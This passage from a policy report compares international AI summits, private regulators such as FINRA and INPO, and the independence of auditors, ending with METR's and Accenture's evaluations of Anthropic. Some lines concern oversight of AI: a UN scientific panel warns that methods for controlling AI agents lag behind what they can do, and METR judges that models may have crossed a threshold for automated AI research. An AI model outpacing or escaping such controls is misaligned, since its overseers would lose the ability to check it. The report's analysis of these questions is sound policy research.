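The organisations described their own decisions and could leave out careless ones, so the cases can't show how often they ignored the framework. Some of the practices began before a company signed up or would have suited it anyway. The reporting duty has produced useful advice, but it has not given outsiders a way to detect breaches.

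### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held international AI summits since 2023, with companies attending. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the subject widened from the existential risks of frontier AI at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain to AI's practical effects at the New Delhi summit. Participation also widened. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) note that officials from rich countries and technology companies dominated the first two summits.

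| Summit | Who took part | What they agreed | What companies did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A small group, mainly from governments and companies | A declaration on AI risks by 28 countries and the EU | Some gave government testers early access to models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar group | A further declaration, and safety pledges by 16 companies | Several published their first safety frameworks |
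| Paris, February 2025 | More civil society groups, mostly American and European | A declaration that the US and Britain refused to sign | No clear change |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A more global group | A declaration and two voluntary company commitments | No clear change |

The best evidence that a summit affected companies comes from the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The timing is hard to explain without the pledge. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it did not prompt those.

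The New Delhi declaration had the support of 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration was not binding. Companies separately agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their AI systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies involved.

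The first promise required little new from some of them. Anthropic had been publishing data on the use of Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. A company that began publishing only after New Delhi would be better evidence that the summit had an effect. The language promise could matter more, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But without a baseline and a target, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether testing has improved because of the summit.

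Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, though people had discussed them in the corridors.

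### The UN's Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

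The main written outcome was a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw agreement in four broad areas: AI's promise and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. A company could agree with all four without changing a product or delaying a release.

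The consultations beforehand revealed more. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first, as ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports. Anyone seeking a global agreement on AI safety now knows that many governments will probably expect help with computing power, skills or infrastructure in return.

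The Dialogue also gave a new scientific panel an audience. Its 40 members reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. They warned that methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. This warning could help a regulator decide what to examine. But the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

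Participation did not guarantee influence either. According to the Global Network Initiative, people in several discussion groups at a side event in Geneva complained that international AI forums don't show how contributions affect the outcome. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) praises the organisers for bringing in more voices from Asia and Africa, but points out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. A frontier developer would not lose any customers, contracts or licences by ignoring the summary.

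### Does talk delay regulation or prepare for it?

Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners documented many of AI's harms long before the Dialogue, so the main task now is to address them. More discussion can do damage if it gives governments a reason to wait.

This probably happened with online tracking in the United States. In December 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, backed a proposed browser setting, Do Not Track, that would ask websites not to track users across the web. Members of Congress proposed laws to require something similar. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, brought advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups together to decide what websites should do when they received the signal. The White House announced in February 2012 that advertisers would honour such a setting, which made a law look less urgent.

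The group then spent years arguing, partly over what counted as tracking. The main advertising alliance walked out in 2013. The consortium closed the group in January 2019, by which time few websites obeyed the signal. Congress might have failed to pass a law anyway, but companies could point to the talks when anyone asked for one. California law later required companies to respect a similar signal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included a claim that it had ignored this later signal.

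Brazil's internet law supports the opposite view. In 2009 the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from government, business, civil society and universities, adopted ten principles for the internet. The Ministry of Justice drew on them when it opened an online consultation that year. The ministry first asked the public which problems a law should address, then published a draft and invited comments on each article. The resulting law, the Marco Civil, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's Brazilian turnover for breaking the law's rules on personal data. President Dilma Rousseff signed it at the opening of NETmundial.

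Discussion alone was not enough in Brazil either. The bill reached Congress in 2011 and stalled, with telephone companies opposing its rule on equal treatment of internet traffic. Rousseff made it a priority only after Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence had spied on Brazilians. But by then Brazil already had a detailed bill that many groups had helped to write.

A Brazilian ministry had started its discussion in order to write a law, whereas nobody in the United States had committed to passing one if the Do Not Track talks failed. The Global Dialogue is more like the American case, because no government has promised to legislate on the results. Aneja and Gupta want it to separate questions that still need debate from harms that are already well documented, and to set out mandatory disclosures and other enforceable rules for those harms. Participants in a discussion summarised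 by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, planned for New York in May 2027, so it may not have long to do this.

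## What separates private regulators that constrained companies from those that did not?

Private regulators, unlike discussion forums, have rules to enforce, but rules alone have not been enough to constrain companies. Private regulators could cut off brokerages in the United States and garment factories in Bangladesh from their customers, and sometimes did. American chemical companies faced no comparable threat, and when their trade association added outside auditors to its programme, researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents.

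### Forty initiatives and a verdict of failure

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the harshest general assessment of multistakeholder bodies. It covers 40 initiatives that set standards in more than one country, including FSC and the Global Network Initiative. Over ten years, MSI Integrity analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures, interviewed hundreds of people and observed some of the initiatives' meetings. The report concludes that such bodies can help companies and campaigners learn from one another, but nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

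Most of the figures behind this verdict describe procedures. Few initiatives give a board seat to the people their rules are meant to protect (13% of those that disclose their board members), as the 2017 count also found. Almost a third of all the initiatives have no complaints mechanism, and of the 27 that have one, only seven disclose the outcomes of specific complaints. Of 18 initiatives that can discipline members, 11 name those they have suspended or expelled. Few of the oldest initiatives had recently measured their effects on the people their rules are meant to protect.

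A body with these gaps will probably miss many offenders, but it may still have some effect. An initiative that never measured its results may have had good ones, and companies sometimes improve because their managers learn something useful. Good procedures don't guarantee results either, since FSC has balanced voting and yearly audits, yet its certificates have reduced forest loss in some places and not in others.

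MSI Integrity also points to factories that collapsed or caught fire after passing audits. These cases show that auditors can miss lethal dangers, but not how often they catch them. The organisation's interviews with almost 120 workers and villagers in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon are more direct evidence. Its director, Amelia Evans, describes them in MSI Integrity's *The Limitations of Ethical Certification and the Power of Employee Ownership*. Few of the people interviewed knew much about the initiatives that were supposed to protect them, so even a well-designed complaints procedure would have done them little good.

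Bennett Freeman replied in a blog series for the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic that it was premature to declare the initiatives unfit for purpose. Freeman had a stake in the argument, having co-founded the Global Network Initiative and served as its board secretary for ten years. He wrote that the founders meant the initiatives to supplement governments that could not or would not act, not replace them. He also pointed out that it is hard to count violations that did not happen. But he accepted that each of the four initiatives he had worked on had serious flaws, such as the absence of trade unions from the board of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing factories.

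Evans answered that three decades of experiments were enough. She thought outside pressure might bring small improvements, but that these bodies share power with companies when they need to limit corporate power.

Freeman explains why proof of success is scarce but doesn't supply any. Both sides want governments to regulate more, and MSI Integrity accepts that the initiatives can achieve something when companies want to change. They disagree mainly about companies that don't want to change. Four private regulators outside the 40 provide some evidence on that question.

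### What outside auditors added to Responsible Care

Economists have studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, more closely than most private regulators. King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

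Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. In a stricter model that removed lasting differences between firms, membership had no statistically significant effect, but that result rests only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

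Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same years. After 1990, non-members improved faster, while members continued to improve at about their old pace. The trade association could still have presented the industry-wide drop as a success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the selection effect. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not themselves change pollution at the plant studied, such as the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join, and its membership would then cover a plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. This approach works only if the company doesn't transfer cleaner methods from one plant to the other.

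Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, but the size of this increase is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working version of their study with fewer plants, found that pollution relative to a plant's size rose by 7–9% in some calculations and did not clearly change in others. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

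The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

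A likely explanation is that an explosion costs a plant's owner a great deal, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the plant's neighbours. Companies therefore had good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, even though nobody would punish them for ignoring it. This is also a reason not to judge a body only by its procedures, because the programme had no outside checks or serious penalties in the years these studies cover.

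From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with nonmembers' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

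The auditors' task helps to explain these results. In a conference draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting and reviewing its goals. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a plant could pass without becoming cleaner. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for the programme to add. Some companies may have prepared for certification as soon as the association announced it in 2002. If so, a comparison that starts in 2005 would understate the effect.

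The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. It gives no figures for non-members, so a reader can't tell whether the Responsible Care programme contributed to the fall.

### Contracts that unions could enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for Western brands had visited factories in the building, but their checklists mainly covered working conditions, not structural safety. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

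The Accord was a contract that required brands to disclose their suppliers, accept inspections by independent engineers and make sure factories could afford the repairs. The Accord published the engineers' findings and each factory's progress. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

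The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award. The unions brought two cases in 2016, accusing brands of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. Both brands settled before a ruling, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

The Accord's engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, and by 2019 about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections had been fixed. An engineer can confirm such repairs by checking whether a building has fire doors or a stronger column. More than 100 factories lost the right to supply the Accord's brands. But the inspections protected workers only from the hazards they covered. In 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory the Accord had inspected. The Accord did not check boilers at the time but later began to.

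It is harder to say how much the threat of arbitration contributed. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Unions had no comparable power to take the Alliance's members to arbitration. Yet the Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that would not cooperate, and when it closed in 2018 it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs.

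The similar repair rates suggest that losing a large group of customers was enough to get most factory owners to make repairs. Campaigners' comparisons with the Accord may also have made the Alliance stricter. Arbitration served a different purpose, to keep the brands from neglecting their own promises once public attention faded.

The Accord had little help from Bangladesh's own regulators, who had failed to make factories safe, but it still needed the government to let it operate. After a long court fight over whether it could stay, it handed its work in Bangladesh in 2020 to a new council that also includes factory owners. Brands and unions signed a new binding agreement in 2021.

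### Nuclear operators under each other's eyes

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to INPO.

About every two years INPO sends a team to each plant for a detailed inspection. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good practice looks like and are hard to fool. INPO then rates the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but chief executives hear them at a private meeting in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and it requires its customers to belong to INPO.

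Embarrassment did not always work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment, and the two most senior executives soon left.

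Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, INPO had three advantages over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, those companies competed less with one another because governments regulated their business, and it had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

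A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and most now go a year without one. But every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and economists later found that reactors ran more reliably when their owners had to sell power in competitive markets. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, a serious danger that both INPO's and the Commission's inspectors had missed.

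### Why a brokerage can't leave FINRA

Companies planning a standards authority for AI have cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerages, which buy and sell shares and other securities for customers.

In 1938 Congress allowed brokerages to form associations that would police their own members. Some firms stayed out and were regulated directly by the Securities and Exchange Commission until Congress ended that option in 1983. Almost any firm that trades with the public must now join a registered association, and the only one is FINRA, formed in a 2007 merger. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to close its brokerage business.

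The SEC supervises FINRA closely. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules, can change existing ones, inspects FINRA's work and can remove its directors. A firm facing discipline from FINRA first has a hearing before a panel that usually includes two people from the industry. The firm can then appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's bylaws require more public members than industry members on its board. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. This prevents the largest brokerages from outvoting everyone else. However, the board itself appoints the public members, so they don't answer to a public electorate, and some have had careers in finance.

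Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's budget of more than $1 billion a year, which funds a lot of inspection. In 2011 FINRA and the SEC together examined more than half of all brokerages, while the SEC alone, funded by Congress, examined about 8% of investment advisers. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to punish firms for the income. It publishes how it spends them, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $27.7 million for better tools for examinations, investigations and discipline.

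### Expulsions and repeat offenders

FINRA uses its heaviest penalties often enough for member firms to take them seriously. In 2016 it expelled 24 firms and barred 517 people from working for any member.

FINRA's disciplinary actions have since fallen, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Total penalties rose by 77%, from $87 million to $154 million, but that increase overstates how tough enforcement was. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that fines rose only from $59 million to $75 million, while compensation for customers fell from $23 million to $15 million. The remainder, about $64 million compared with $5 million in 2024, must be profits that firms had to give up, and one or two large cases could account for most of it.

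Fewer cases could mean less misconduct, weaker enforcement or more settlements without formal action. According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, the totals leave out investigations that end informally. The lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) see "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. In the same article, executives of small brokerages complain that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. If they are right, large firms have an advantage that the reserved board seats don't remove. Testing the claim would require comparing how FINRA treats similar offences at small and large firms.

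FINRA has also missed major frauds. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received warnings from at least five sources that Allen Stanford's bank was running a fraud, which eventually cost investors billions of dollars. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had not followed up the warnings properly.

The best evidence on repeat offenders comes from the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, who studied the records of all registered financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and a third of those had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after being caught, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

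FINRA can end a career, but it often lets people with bad records keep working. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually poor records set aside money that they can't spend without its permission. The study doesn't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because nearly every brokerage has to belong, which leaves no good comparison group. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' records, which also lets customers check an adviser before handing over their savings.

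### Can a private body lawfully expel a firm?

The legal power that makes FINRA effective has also attracted lawsuits. The best-known challenger is Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel after the firm charged customers a $5,000 monthly account fee, among other things. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that Alpine argued in the alternative that FINRA has too much government power for a private body, or that it is part of the government and its officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

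In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) stresses that the ruling was narrow and left FINRA's other powers alone. Judge Walker wanted to go further, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) quotes his view that FINRA probably exercises significant executive authority as a private body and so "subverts the constitutional design". The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA intact but set no precedent.

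FINRA has mostly won in court since then. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit by Alpine and another brokerage. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, she held that FINRA is private and ruled in its favour on seven of eight counts. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the eighth claimed a right to a jury trial, which the firms would have to pursue in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Howell relied on firms' ability to appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to court.

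FINRA's power to impose fines without a jury is now seriously vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC can't impose fines for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants have a right to a jury, and brokers want the same protection from FINRA. On 16 June 2026 another appeals court ruled against Eric Smith, who had founded a brokerage but never registered with FINRA and argued that it had no power over him. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges also raised doubts about how the SEC and FINRA decide cases without juries. If a later court acted on those doubts, FINRA might have to go to trial for fines it can now impose itself.

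According to Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), the firms behind another lawsuit, filed in Delaware in April 2026, argue that a public complaint from FINRA can immediately cut a brokerage off from the market, before the SEC has reviewed the case. These firms have an interest in describing FINRA harshly, but if banks and customers do avoid an accused brokerage, the threat of a complaint may influence brokerages more than the final fine.

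The Alpine ruling suggests that a regulator modeled on FINRA may be slow to expel firms. A private body with voluntary members can usually expel one under its own rules, because the member agreed to them. Once the law makes membership a condition of doing business, expulsion puts the firm out of business, and judges are likely to want a public authority to review the decision before it takes effect. That review protects firms from abuse, but it gives a determined firm more time to keep operating. Alpine was still fighting its expulsion in court four years after FINRA first ordered it.

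### Seven private regulators compared

| Private regulator | What companies must do | Who checks | Heaviest sanction | What a company loses by leaving | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Adopt management practices | The companies themselves; outside auditors too since 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Membership of a trade association | Fewer accidents, but no fall in emissions |
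| Bangladesh Accord | Get factories to repair specific hazards | Independent engineers | Arbitration for brands; loss of orders for factories. Both used | Brands: reputation. Factories: many large customers | About 90% of first-round repairs done; the rival Alliance reported a similar rate |
| INPO | Run reactors to a high standard | INPO staff and other operators | Referral to the federal regulator, used at least twice | Insurance | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
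| FINRA | Follow rules approved by the SEC | FINRA staff | Expulsion, used often | The right to trade with the public | Many expulsions; effect on misconduct unknown |
| FSC | Meet a forestry standard | Auditors the company pays | Cutting all ties, used on large companies | A label, though rivals exist | Less forest loss in some places |
| ICANN | Obey contracts and policies | ICANN staff | Loss of the contract, used on registrars | The right to sell generic domains | Faster takedowns since 2024, cause uncertain |
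| Global Network Initiative | Make good-faith efforts | Assessors the company pays | Expulsion, no known use | Some reputation | Better procedures; effect on users unknown |

FINRA, INPO, ICANN and the Accord most clearly made companies do things they resisted. They were also the regulators under which companies had the most to lose, including the Bangladeshi factories that depended on the Accord's brands. A disaster was not enough to produce a strong regulator, because Responsible Care followed one, as INPO and the Accord did, but was weaker. A balanced board was not enough either, because civil society has a large share of the votes in the Global Network Initiative but none in INPO, which constrained companies more.

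The effects of the other differences are hard to separate. FINRA and INPO are both hard for members to leave and closely supervised by a federal regulator, so their records can't show whether either condition would have been enough alone. The Accord had no such regulator, but courts could enforce its contracts, and its inspectors looked for physical faults, which are much easier to confirm than a "good-faith effort". INPO also had few members, and they had an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. Even if each difference is treated as either present or absent, five of them can combine in 32 ways, and there are only seven cases to compare.

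The outcomes also cannot be compared on one scale, because repairs, emissions and expulsions measure different things. A body that expels many firms may be strict, or it may have failed to prevent misconduct.

Comparisons within a single industry avoid some of these problems. In the chemical industry, outside auditors made no measurable difference when the rules set no limit on pollution. In Bangladesh, factories completed about the same share of repairs whether or not unions could take the brands to arbitration. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if factories could have ignored the inspectors without losing orders.

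## Can auditors be independent of the companies they check?

FSC and the Global Network Initiative let companies choose and pay their own auditors, a conflict of interest that can reward leniency. In the best experiment on the subject, pollution auditors in India reported far more honestly once someone other than the audited company picked them, paid them and rechecked their readings. Some outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work without pay, which removes part of the conflict. But the companies still choose the assessors, decide what they see, and can keep some evidence out of the published reports.

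### Why leniency can pay

An auditor who cares only about money will overlook a violation if

profit from repeat work > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $30,000 a year from one customer. The customer will stay for another five years after a favourable report and leave after an unfavourable one, so a false favourable report is worth $150,000 to the auditor. If someone exposes the false report, the auditor loses its accreditation and, with it, $1 million in profits from other customers. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $50,000, so the auditor gains $100,000 on average by lying.

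If an outsider assigns the auditors, an auditor's report no longer affects its future work, and even a 5% risk is enough to deter a false one. Rechecking can also work, even if the company still chooses its auditor. If inspectors repeat one audit in five and always spot a false report, the auditor's expected loss from filing one rises to at least $200,000, which makes honest reporting more profitable.

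Small, specialised auditors are harder to deter from leniency. If an auditor's other customers are worth only $150,000 in total, a 20% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $30,000, far less than it gains from being lenient. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a firm that audits only those companies will have few other customers to lose.

Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a company that wants a lenient report can look for one who isn't.

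### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could decertify a firm for false reporting. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

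Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They put about half, chosen at random, under new rules for two years.

Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

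Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

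A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit. Without a regulator willing to act, better audits might have made the reports more accurate but done little to reduce pollution.

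Random assignment of the plants avoids the selection effect, so this is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of certified and uncertified forests. Its main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes together. They found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year but could not separate the effects of the other parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

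### Factory audits and credit ratings

Evidence from other industries suggests that payment is only part of the problem. In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had inspected the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

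These are correlations in reported violations, and nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run. But the result for returning auditors suggests that familiarity can weaken an inspector's judgement even when no money depends on the outcome. The result for training suggests that auditors can be independent and still do their job badly.

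Credit ratings show the damage a conflict of interest can do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to a rival agency. Many top-rated securities then collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

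The crisis had many causes, so it does not prove that payment distorted the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Reformers have mostly left the basic arrangement alone. After a series of American accounting scandals, Congress created a body in 2002 to oversee auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge up front, so that they would earn something even if the customer disliked the rating, but the customer still chose the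 agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, but each could withdraw at any time.

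Anthropic went further in October by giving six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information from its reports but can't veto publication.

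The first results appeared on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

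Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for a company that wants to slow the race, but the same redactions would also hide a weak argument. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

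A second METR report from the same day offers some evidence that METR was not simply lenient. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's published assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgment it could have left out if it had wanted only to please the company.

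Critics doubt that METR can be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

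Gyges published this criticism a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR answered part of it in its November reports by publishing an uncomfortable finding, but did not answer the point about authority. The finding on social ties in factory audits is also relevant, since friendships between auditors and company staff could influence METR's work even though it refuses payment.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm to test its newest models and safeguards from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Publishing a damning report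 could lose Accenture a customer and damage its relationship with an important supplier.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem with paying its own evaluators. It said that funding from a shared pool or from government would be better, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but taking them is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that standard.

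### OpenAI's four assessors

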